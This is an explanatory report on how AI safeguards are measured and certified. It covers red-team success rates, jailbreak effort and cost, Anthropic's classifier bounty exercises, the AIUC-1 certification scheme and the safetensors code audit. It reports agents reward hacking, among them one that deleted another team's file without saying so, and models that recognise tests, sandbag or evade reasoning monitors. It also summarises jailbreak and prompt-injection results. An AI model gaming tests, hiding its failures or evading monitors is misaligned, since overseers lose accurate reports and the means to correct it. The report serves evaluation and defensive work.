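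The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of the attempts the tool will face and that their outcomes are independent. Neither assumption holds for deliberate attacks, though both are reasonable for some other measurements. For example, if a filter wrongly blocks none of 900 harmless prompts drawn at random from a customer's traffic, its false positive rate on that traffic is probably below 0.33%.

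*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's commentary, gives an example. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a setting that replaces permission requests with an automatic safety check. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test how well it resisted prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then tried one targeted attack and succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of runs.

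Treated as 720 independent trials, the firm's result gives an upper bound of about 0.42%. But ten runs of one scenario are not ten separate pieces of evidence, because a safeguard that stops an attack once will often stop it again. Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of trials:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If ρ is 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent runs, and the bound rises to 2.3%. If repeats always gave the same outcome, the 720 runs would be equivalent to only 72 independent runs, and the bound would be 4.1%.

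Even the 4.1% bound is far below 60%, and the rest of the gap comes from the choice of attack. The bound covers, at best, attacks like the 72 in the test, while Rehberger could design a different one and reuse it once it worked. His sample was small, so the 60–80% is rough, but a handful of successes is enough to show that the true rate for that attack was not near zero. Heaton treats the 0.00% as a narrow claim that readers could easily mistake for a broad one, and does not accuse anyone of dishonesty.

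Results also depend heavily on who is attacking. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to get past the safeguards of AI models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people took part in a November 2026 contest. They sent about 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got past the safeguards 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8% per attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success and everyone had made the average number of attempts, about 1,260, practically every participant would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 did, about 26%, so the 2.8% rate describes neither the typical participant nor the best one. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill and the reuse of successful attacks are likely to explain part of the gap.

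A red team's success rate can also overstate the danger from ordinary users, because expert testers may succeed far more often than the people who will actually attack the product. For a determined attacker, however, the average success rate over many attempts matters less than how long it takes to find an attack that works.

### Effort to first failure

Some assessors measure how many hours or attempts, or how much money, attackers need to make a safeguard fail for the first time. This is called effort to first failure. The tool's maker can compare it with the resources that the threat model assumes an attacker has. If the model assumes a week and the testers needed only an afternoon, the safeguard has failed, regardless of what share of attempts it blocked.

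The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

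The most recent time comes from a newspaper report, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026), which says the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The model and the type of request may both differ from those in the earlier comparison, so this time should not be read as continuing the same trend. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the red team said that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, and that some requests are much easier to get through than others. For example, a company may have put most of its effort into blocking weapons questions, and a model that takes hours to jailbreak on those may take far less time on another subject.

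Other assessors estimate the cost of an attack in money. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would pay to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. For those two, the test gives only a minimum cost, because a larger budget might have succeeded.

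A single time to first failure is also a very noisy measurement. If attackers have the same chance of success in every hour of work, one observed time of six hours is compatible, at the 95% level, with an average anywhere from about 1.6 to 240 hours. Under the same assumption, the times for two equally strong systems, each attacked once, would differ 40-fold or more about 5% of the time. Real searches may be less erratic, because experts often work through known methods in order, but repeated searches by separate teams would still give a much more precise estimate than a single search.

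The measure covers the time needed to discover an attack, which can be far longer than the time needed to use it. If the discoverer publishes a method that took 100 hours to find, the next person may need only minutes. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed scale includes ease of deployment, which makes it a useful addition to a count of hours. Automation can also make old figures obsolete, because a safeguard that once took an expert several hours to break may take much less human time when a program does the searching. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

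### The Constitutional Classifiers exercises

Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers show how the budget, the version and the success rule affect a result. These classifiers filter a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a private exercise in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

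Anthropic then improved the system and invited the public to attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

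The public result is compatible with the private one. If we assume for simplicity that the chance of success per hour is constant, a 3,000-hour search that finds nothing gives an upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were one per 3,700 hours, as in the public exercise, a 3,000-hour search would still find nothing about 44% of the time. The comparison is rough because the filters and questions had changed, but it shows that the private result had ruled out little.

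The total hours were also divided among participants, who averaged about 16 hours each in the private exercise and about 11 in the public one. Neither exercise shows what a single skilled attacker could do over several months, using everything learned along the way.

Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in 3,000 hours of red-teaming, no one found a universal jailbreak that got an early version of the guarded model to answer in similar detail to an unguarded model. Shortening this to "no one broke it in 3,000 hours" would drop the conditions on model version, type of jailbreak and level of detail.

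Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected to the success rule because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic's paper bases the rule on threats that would require many exchanges with the model, such as making illegal substances at scale. Getting one answer is a limited success for an attacker who needs ten detailed ones, but Willison's approach of counting partial successes is better if a single answer could do serious damage.

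The choice of rule makes a large difference. All 339 participants in the public test passed the first question, and only four passed the last. The 339 probably excludes people who never passed the first question, so it does not give a success rate. In a separate automated test, the improved filters let through 4.4% of 10,000 generated attack prompts, compared with 86% for the model without them. That is a big improvement, but about 440 attacks still succeeded against a system whose headline result concerned universal jailbreaks.

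Anthropic gives two reasons why the public test was easier than a real attack. Participants could submit answers to a grading program that quickly told them whether they had succeeded, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the filters. Both points are fair, but the second depends on Anthropic noticing the attack.

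The evidence on Anthropic's later safeguards is less direct. Claude Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's test in July 2026, which is encouraging, but the test covered the model's safeguards as a whole and does not show how much any classifier contributed. The AI Security Institute's automated attack five months earlier is a reason not to treat even the best-defended systems as unbreakable.

### How results vary between models

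Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to publish safety results for many models in one place. Its most widely reported figures are about cheating by AI agents, which Gray Swan calls reward hacking. An agent cheats when it takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

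The test consists of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These runs involve no attacks on the agent and test no separate safety tool, so the figures do not show whether a filter or sandbox works. They do indicate how much cheating such a tool would have to catch. If a monitor missed 10% of cheating cases for every model, cheating would go undetected in 0.08% of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.3% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

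The tracker also has results closer to ordinary red-teaming. Gray Swan has tested 54 models to measure how often jailbreak attempts get help with chemical or biological weapons. The table shows three models from November 2026.

| Model | Chemical misuse: success per attempt | Biological misuse: success per attempt | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
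| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them differ. Gemini 4 Neon cheats ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, while attacks seeking biological help succeed against it about twice as often. A customer would therefore learn little from the cheating ranking about how much better one model resists misuse than another.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves if each model faces the same attacks under the same conditions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to reduce the risk that developers train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the scores.

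### Grading errors and test recognition

All these figures depend on correctly judging which attacks succeeded. In Anthropic's public exercise, a language model compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and judged whether the two shared enough detail. Anthropic later found that this grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, and estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. Participants usually submitted again. Anthropic also regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

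An error rate of 0.26% is negligible when half of all attacks succeed, but it matters much more when successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 attacks succeed and the grader wrongly counts 0.5% of the failed ones as successes. The report will then contain about 50 false successes and at most 10 real ones. If only one attack succeeds and the grader misses it, the report will show no successful attacks even though the safeguard is flawed. People can check every reported success by hand, but they also need to check a sample of the attacks reported as failed, which is more tedious and easier to skip.

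A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It might refuse a request it would otherwise answer, or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). One sign of test awareness is that the model writes in its reasoning about how somebody will grade or reward it, which OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

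OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that future Astra models will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. That goes further than the finding, since more frequent signs of awareness do not show that a model recognises every test, or that it acts differently when it does.

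In the worst case, a model always behaves well in the test runs it recognises, so only the other runs are informative. If it recognised 41.1% of runs, only about 530 of 900 clean runs would be informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.33% to about 0.56%. If it recognised 95%, only 45 would be informative, and the bound would be about 6.4%.

Evaluators who can read a model's written reasoning can check it for signs that the model suspects a test, but this works only if the model writes its suspicions down. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Test awareness is mainly a concern for agents and for general-purpose models used as filters. A small classifier that only scores each prompt is much less able to reason about whether it is being tested, though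 its scores may still differ between test prompts and real ones.

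## Certification based on red-team testing

A red-team report describes what the testers tried and what happened, and leaves the reader to judge whether the result is good enough. In certification, a certifier decides whether a named product meets written criteria and sets a date when that decision expires. Some schemes also require the holder to keep passing new tests until then.

Certification helps a bank choosing between two prompt filters. Separate red-team reports will probably differ in their attackers, budgets and grading rules, so their numbers are hard to compare. If both filters hold a certificate from the same scheme, the bank at least knows that they met the same criteria, and knows when to check again.

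A badge on a sales page omits nearly all the detail of the test behind it. A filter that stopped every attack gets the same badge as one that barely passed. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that even technically rigorous evaluations can offer little insight if reported selectively or obscurely.

### How AIUC-1 works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that co-founder Kvist likened the scheme to SOC 2, a security report that start-ups use to win the trust of large customers.

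The scheme certifies agents, not filters or sandboxes sold separately, but many of its criteria concern such tools. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system) in July 2026, reproduces the criteria released that month. The 51 requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Most are for policies, records or technical safeguards, but six are for tests by outside experts at least every three months. These tests cover harmful answers, answers outside the agent's intended subject, invented facts, misuse of the agent's tools, attacks such as prompt injection, and any further risks the company seeking certification has listed for itself.

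Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, describes the procedure in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). The company seeking certification chooses which agent to submit, and Schellman suggests starting with the riskiest. AIUC's staff then compare the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the requirements (a gap assessment) and help it supply what is missing, including technical changes. Next, AIUC attacks the agent as it runs in production. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

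AIUC likewise says that accredited auditors assess the controls, while AIUC itself runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing all the material. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the maker of a certified customer-service agent, a certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if technical tests take place at least every three months.

Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, from another audit firm, explains that companies fix the vulnerabilities that testing reveals before they receive the certificate. This makes the agent safer, but a buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell how many tests the agent failed at first. The repairs may also cover only the known attacks, as with any retest. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), from a company that sells red-teaming software, reports that AIUC expands its library of attacks every quarter,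 which reduces this risk.

### The missing pass mark

None of the 51 requirements limits how many failures an agent may have. The detailed controls for the six kinds of outside test call for regular testing and records of the results and fixes, but they set no maximum attack success rate. AIUC keeps a separate list of the evidence it accepts, which could include a limit.

Promotional accounts make the scheme sound like a clear-cut exam. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the notes to a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, says that an agent either passes thousands of adversarial scans or does not. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, written by Limebear for the certified voice-AI company ElevenLabs, says that the tests produce pass and fail rates for each category of risk. Rates are more informative than a verdict, but they make the missing pass mark more important. If an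 agent withstands 97% of prompt injections, a buyer will want to know whether AIUC would also have accepted 90%.

One can reasonably argue against a single limit on failure rates, because an agent that can issue refunds needs a lower rate than one that drafts summaries for a person to check. AIUC takes this view in its advice on banks, which says that each bank, not the assessor, should decide whether a deployment is too risky. A bank can do that only if it sees the failure rates. AIUC's example record for such a decision includes the acceptance criteria, findings, fixes and retests, which is more than certificate holders usually publish.

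It is also unclear what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test. Mindgard found no public procedure for repairs or grace periods and advises companies to ask their auditor beforehand. Buyers therefore can't be sure that AIUC withdraws a certificate as soon as an agent fails a test.

For the hypothetical prompt filter, the wording of the controls matters as much as the pass mark, because AIUC separates what a company should do from what it may do. Under the requirement on input filtering, a company should put automated moderation in front of the model, and it may periodically check the filter's accuracy, false positives and false negatives. Under a different requirement, it may run an agent's code in a sandbox.

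If the filter were part of a certified agent, the certificate would be weak evidence for the maker's figures of 99% and 1%, because the quarterly attacks test the agent and its filter together and a good result could come from either. None of the six requirements for outside testing mentions harmless requests that the filter wrongly blocks.

### KPMG's certificate

On 27 August 2026 KPMG's American firm announced that AIUC had certified aIQ Capture, an AI platform that KPMG built to gather knowledge from across an organisation. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 technical tests, on topics including invented answers, high-risk subjects, unsafe content and prompt injection.

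The certificate implies that someone attacked the platform as well as reading its documents, and that AIUC judged that the results met its own criteria. It covers one named platform, so it is not evidence about KPMG's other AI systems.

The announcement does not give the model version, the tools and data the agent could access, the number of failed tests, the fixes or the auditor's name. A customer would need the full report for these details. The tools matter because a successful prompt injection does less damage when the agent can only read documents than when it can also send them. The number of failures matters because "more than 900 tests" measures only how much testing was done, and the platform could have failed none of them or several dozen before the repairs.

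Even a perfect score would be weaker evidence about each risk than the total of 900 tests suggests, because the tests are divided among several risks. If 100 of them were prompt injections and every attack failed, the upper bound on the success rate for prompt injection would be 3%, rather than the 0.33% that 900 failed prompt injections would give.

Other holders report very different totals. ElevenLabs counted 5,835 tests in 14 categories, while Intercom, which makes customer-service software, mentions more than a thousand scenarios. The totals may differ partly because the agents do, since a voice agent faces risks that a text agent does not. Companies may also count differently. Sensiba says that every agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before certification, so one of KPMG's "tests" may contain several prompts. Without a common way of counting, readers can't reliably use the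 totals to compare two certified agents.

Customers can often get more information by asking. Fin advises them to request the report as well as the badge, and to check the report for the certified product, the version of the standard and the test results. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026) records that Cursor, the maker of an AI programming tool, offers its certificates and reports on request.

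The public sees less. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that helped to develop AIUC-1, announced that certified companies could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its public registry of security assurances. The *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) gives the company's name, the version of the standard (1.0) and a date (21 July 2025), but no findings, model version or expiry date. Certificates last 12 months, so after July 2026 a reader would have to ask Alpharun whether its certificate was still valid.

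### Which agent, and which version

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The company seeking the certificate therefore decides what counts as an agent, which agent to submit, and which tools, data and setting the assessment covers. A company could have its most cautious agent certified and sell a more powerful one under the same brand.

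In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposed defining an AI agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and chooses and carries out actions with some autonomy. But it proposed this for the board's glossary, and none of the 51 requirements contains it. The scheme also seems to cover more than this definition does. Recraft (2025), an image-generation company, announced its AIUC-1 certification in December 2025, and Fin lists image generators among the systems that may qualify. Software that only turns a prompt into a picture would not obviously count as an agent under AIUC's definition.

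A precise statement of scope would help buyers more than a definition. Zeltser tells them to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and warns that a vague phrase such as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what they use. AIUC largely agrees. It lists much the same components in its response and warns that a supplier's certificates alone do not show that a bank has set up and controlled its own system properly.

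The agent can also change between tests. If a company replaces the model the day after a quarterly test, the new version could run for nearly three months before the next one. Under AIUC-1, a company should define which changes need formal approval, including a new model or the removal of a safeguard, and test the changed system before releasing it. This partly covers the gap, but these are first-party checks, so the buyer depends on the company's own work until the next quarterly test.

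The standard also changes over time. Mindgard reports that the January 2026 revision altered dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents. Two certificates with the same name may therefore be based on different criteria.

Some certificates also depend on earlier ones. Limebear says companies building on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, had a voice agent certified in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time configuring the tests. Reusing evidence makes sense if the platform handles the relevant risk, but a flaw the assessors missed in the platform could affect every agent built on it. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence".

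### Who accredits the auditors

AIUC accredits the firms that audit against AIUC-1. Limebear presents this as a distinctive feature of the scheme. Zeltser considers it a weakness, because the claim that AIUC-1 is a standard then depends on AIUC's own authority.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organisation governs its AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. Auditors first spend a day or two reviewing documents and meeting the people in charge. Typically four to twelve weeks later, they test whether the organisation is managing its AI risks effectively in practice. Certification runs on a three-year cycle with annual surveillance audits.

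Bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 have to meet a standard themselves. According to iTeh Standards' summary, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), it adds requirements to the general rules for management-system certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1. A certifier that meets them can seek accreditation from a national body. The general rules bar certifiers from selling management-system consultancy, but they do not apply to AIUC-1, which certifies agents, and AIUC can help a company close its gaps and then test the result.

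This supervision does not make an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate better evidence that an agent withstands attack. According to Mindgard's comparison of the two, ISO/IEC 42001 includes no technical testing of that kind. A company could run a well-governed AI programme and still release a prompt filter that a persistent attacker can bypass within hours.

The two systems are easy to confuse because the same firms work in both. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises the firm's audits of operational controls for AIUC-1 and mentions its accreditation by American, Dutch and British bodies, but that accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman's (2026) announcement that it had become an AIUC-1 auditor also cites its American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. These credentials are good evidence that a firm knows how to audit, but they do not show that any outside body has examined AIUC's criteria,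 tests or decisions.

Critics have objected to AIUC's commercial position, and its founders have replied that the company's insurance business gives it a reason to be strict. That reply concerns motive, not whether AIUC and its auditors are competent. Zeltser still regards a certificate as useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific controls, and he expects its value to become clearer over several rounds of scrutiny.

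### SOC 2 alongside AIUC-1

In a SOC 2 examination, an accountancy firm assesses the controls of the company that provides the agent against criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and reports its opinion. The criteria always cover security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also tests how they worked over a period. The accountants might check who can access customers' data and how quickly former employees lose their access, but they do not try to trick the agent.

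In 2026 some companies offered customers both a SOC 2 Type II report and an AIUC-1 certificate. Cursor's security page listed only a SOC 2 Type II report until August, when the company added AIUC-1 and two ISO/IEC certificates. ElevenLabs also holds both SOC 2 Type II and AIUC-1. AIUC-1 is designed to complement general security frameworks rather than duplicate them, so a buyer who relies on it alone may learn little about the company's ordinary computer security.

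A SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate can still leave a gap if their scopes do not match. Suppose the SOC 2 report covers a company's main product and the AIUC-1 certificate covers a new agent that runs on separate servers. Both documents could be accurate even if no one has examined the security of those servers. The customer has to check that the SOC 2 report covers the system on which the certified agent runs.

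| Scheme | What it covers | Who does the checking | What the holder receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A named AI agent and its controls | AIUC and an auditor that it accredits | A certificate for 12 months, with tests at least quarterly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | A certification body | A certificate on a three-year cycle, with annual audits |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 | An accreditation body | Accreditation as a certifier |
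| SOC 2 | A service company's controls | An accountancy firm | A report, usually annual |

### Certified testers and certified products

Testers can also hold certificates, though neither of the two credentials described here involves testing a product. Holders of ISACA's AI auditing credential, the AAIA, must earn at least 10 education credits a year and 30 over three years (*How do I maintain my AAIA?*). IEEE, the engineers' professional body, charges members $499 and others $649 for an AI ethics certificate with an exam.

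CREST, a membership body for the security-testing industry, accredits companies that offer services such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) and certifies individual testers. These credentials give a bank hiring a red team useful evidence about the firm's methods and staff. They would be more useful if they covered AI systems specifically, because someone who is good at breaking into networks may have little practice at getting past a guard model.

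If the maker of a prompt filter advertises that "certified experts" red-teamed it, the certification applies to the experts, not the filter. Even competent testers may have worked to a narrow scope or found serious faults.

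## Third-party code audit: from source code to the released package

Testers who attack a prompt filter from outside find only the flaws that affect how it responds. A code auditor reads the filter's source code. Customers usually install a package that the maker has built from source code, so the audit helps them only if the package matches the code the auditor read.

### The safetensors audit

A public audit of safetensors, a file format for AI models, is a good example of the method. A model is mostly a long list of numbers, but the older file format used by PyTorch, a common toolkit for building models, can also carry instructions that run when someone opens the file. An attacker can use it to pass off malicious software as a model. Hugging Face, whose website lets anyone share models, created safetensors to store the numbers without the instructions.

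In 2023 the research group EleutherAI, together with Hugging Face and the AI company Stability AI, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the Safetensors library. According to *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), two consultants did the work in five days, or two person-weeks in all. They examined a single commit, a saved snapshot of the code with its own identifier, so anyone can still look up the exact code they read. They asked whether an attacker could use the library to run code or cause a crash, and whether it checked incoming files properly. They also asked whether its tests included malicious files, and whether the format's definition was precise enough for different programs to read a file in the same way.

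The consultants ran nine automated tools, which look for common coding mistakes, untested code, and outside packages with known vulnerabilities. They read the code by hand, concentrating on how it validates data and uses memory. They also wrote property tests, which generate many random inputs and check that a general rule holds for all of them. Here the rule was that saving a model and loading it again must return the same data.

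One of these tests ran 100 times. By the formula for clean trials, 100 passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, even on inputs like the generated ones. The auditors also had to exclude some odd inputs, such as empty blocks of numbers, because it was unclear from the format's definition whether they were valid. Two of the audit's findings involve the kind of input the test excluded, which is a good reason to read the code as well.

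Of their ten findings, the auditors rated none high in severity, three medium, three low and three informational, and left one undetermined. The most notable flaw allowed a file to be valid in two formats, so two programs could load different models from it. To demonstrate this, the auditors made their own report both a PDF and a ZIP archive. The other two medium findings were a possible arithmetic error and a shortage of tests with malicious files. The auditors rated the library's memory handling as strong, but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak.

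A month later, the auditors reviewed the fixes and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. Hugging Face had addressed six of these by changing the code, the tests or the list of outside packages, and the other three by adding documentation or a warning. It had also fixed the tenth, but reversed the change because the fix rejected models with empty blocks, which other software produces. The second review covered only specific areas, so the version released afterwards contained new code that had been checked less broadly than the original code.

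### From the report to the headline

The audit's summary mentions "significant flaws that could impact system confidentiality, integrity, or availability", which sounds worse than the findings themselves, none of which is high-severity. According to a disclaimer, the work had a time limit and the findings should not be treated as a complete list.

The sponsors announced the same results in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The headline calls the library safe, but the auditors reported only what two people had found in a week. In the text, the sponsors say more carefully that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code, and they acknowledge that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. They also published the full report, so readers could compare it with the announcement. However, the announcement's list of important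 findings omits the auditors' discovery that an attacker could run code through a conversion tool.

### The conversion tool

The tool is a script in the same repository that converts old PyTorch files to safetensors files. To convert a file, the script opened it in a way that would run any instructions hidden inside. The auditors left the severity undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face used the script on its own servers or what protections it had there. They recommended adding a warning in the short term and, later, either loading files more safely or removing the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved.

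In 2024 HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, reported that an attacker could use a malicious PyTorch model to hijack Hugging Face's online conversion service. According to Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face's AI Platform*, the researchers tested this only on their own copy of the service. They concluded that an attacker could pose as the service to propose changes to any repository on the site, and tamper with other people's models during conversion.

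Both reports describe the same type of weakness, in which converting a malicious file runs the code inside it. Dahlgren and colleagues had outlined an attack on Hugging Face's site as a possible scenario. The service probably used the audited script or something close to it, though Security Boulevard's account does not identify the code. HiddenLayer also described the consequences, which the auditors could not judge without knowing how Hugging Face used the script. The problem may have persisted after the finding was marked "resolved" because the repair was a warning, which can stop a person from converting a suspicious file but not an automatic service that converts whatever it receives.

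The audit also did not cover other code that might come with a model. Some models include extra program files, and Hugging Face's diffusers library, which loads models, has a check meant to stop unreviewed files from running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports three high-severity flaws that bypassed this check. All three occurred because the library checked for outside code at a different point from where it loaded it. Hugging Face moved the check in May 2026. A model with its weights in a sound safetensors file could still have exposed its users to these flaws.

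### How much reviewers miss

Auditors cannot report what share of the flaws they missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Researchers can measure that share only on programs whose flaws they already know. In a 2013 experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they may have found more partly because they were more willing to report anything suspicious.

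Specialist auditors with good tools may do better than those developers, but the possibility of a miss affects what a clean report is worth. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that the filter's code contains a serious flaw. If s is that chance and d is the probability that auditors would find such a flaw, the chance that one remains after a clean report is

s(1 − d) / (1 − sd)

If there is a 20% chance that the code contains a flaw, and auditors would find that flaw half the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 11%. If they would find it nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 2%. Buyers rarely have any figure for how often auditors would find such a flaw.

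An audit firm could estimate the total number of flaws by having two people review the same code separately. If one finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *c* of these are found by both, the estimated total is *ab/c*. For example, reviewers who find six and five flaws, with three in common, have found eight different flaws out of an estimated ten. The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but both reviewers tend to spot the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The safetensors report doesn't list who made each finding, so readers cannot do this calculation.

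Telling reviewers what to look for also helps. In another experiment, many developers who had missed a well-known type of vulnerability found it after being warned it was there. Auditors who begin with specific questions, as in the safetensors audit, are therefore likely to find more of the problems those questions cover, but the questions may not help them find other problems.

AI models now review code on a scale that people cannot match. Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587, or 90.6%. The rate of false alarms was therefore low, but the confirmation rate does not measure how many flaws the model missed, since a reviewer who reported one real flaw and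 overlooked a thousand others would score 100%.

There is some evidence that AI reviewers miss bugs. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, used mathematical proof to check critical parts of its software and found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed on a high-effort setting. The company does not present this as a measured miss rate, and the bugs came from one project. Proof is still valuable because it can find some kinds of flaw that both people and AI reviewers overlook.

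### Machine-checked proof

In a machine-checked proof, someone first writes a property the program should have in a formal language. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program has this property, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step. Until recently, such proofs took experts years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. They turned each test into a formal statement that the program would finish normally on every input up to a certain size, and Claude then had to prove that statement.

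Testing every possible input is impractical. An eight-byte input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, which would take nearly 600,000 years to try at a million tests a second, and the proofs cover inputs of up to 64 million bytes. Trying to prove the statements also revealed bugs that earlier testing had missed for years. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, puts their number in the hundreds.

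According to OpenNET, the proofs run to about 180 million lines. That is too much for anyone to read, but anyone with the files can rerun the checker instead. If it accepts the proof, it does not matter whether Claude or a person wrote it. An ordinary audit cannot be rechecked this way, because a second team would have to read the code again and might notice different things. For the property it covers, a machine-checked proof is the strongest evidence about code currently available.

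The reader still has to know which property was proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply to 239 fuzz-test entry points in the 123 libraries, or about two per library, and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not cover functions that those tests never reach, nor do they directly cover the same library on an ordinary laptop, where a different processor runs different compiled code.

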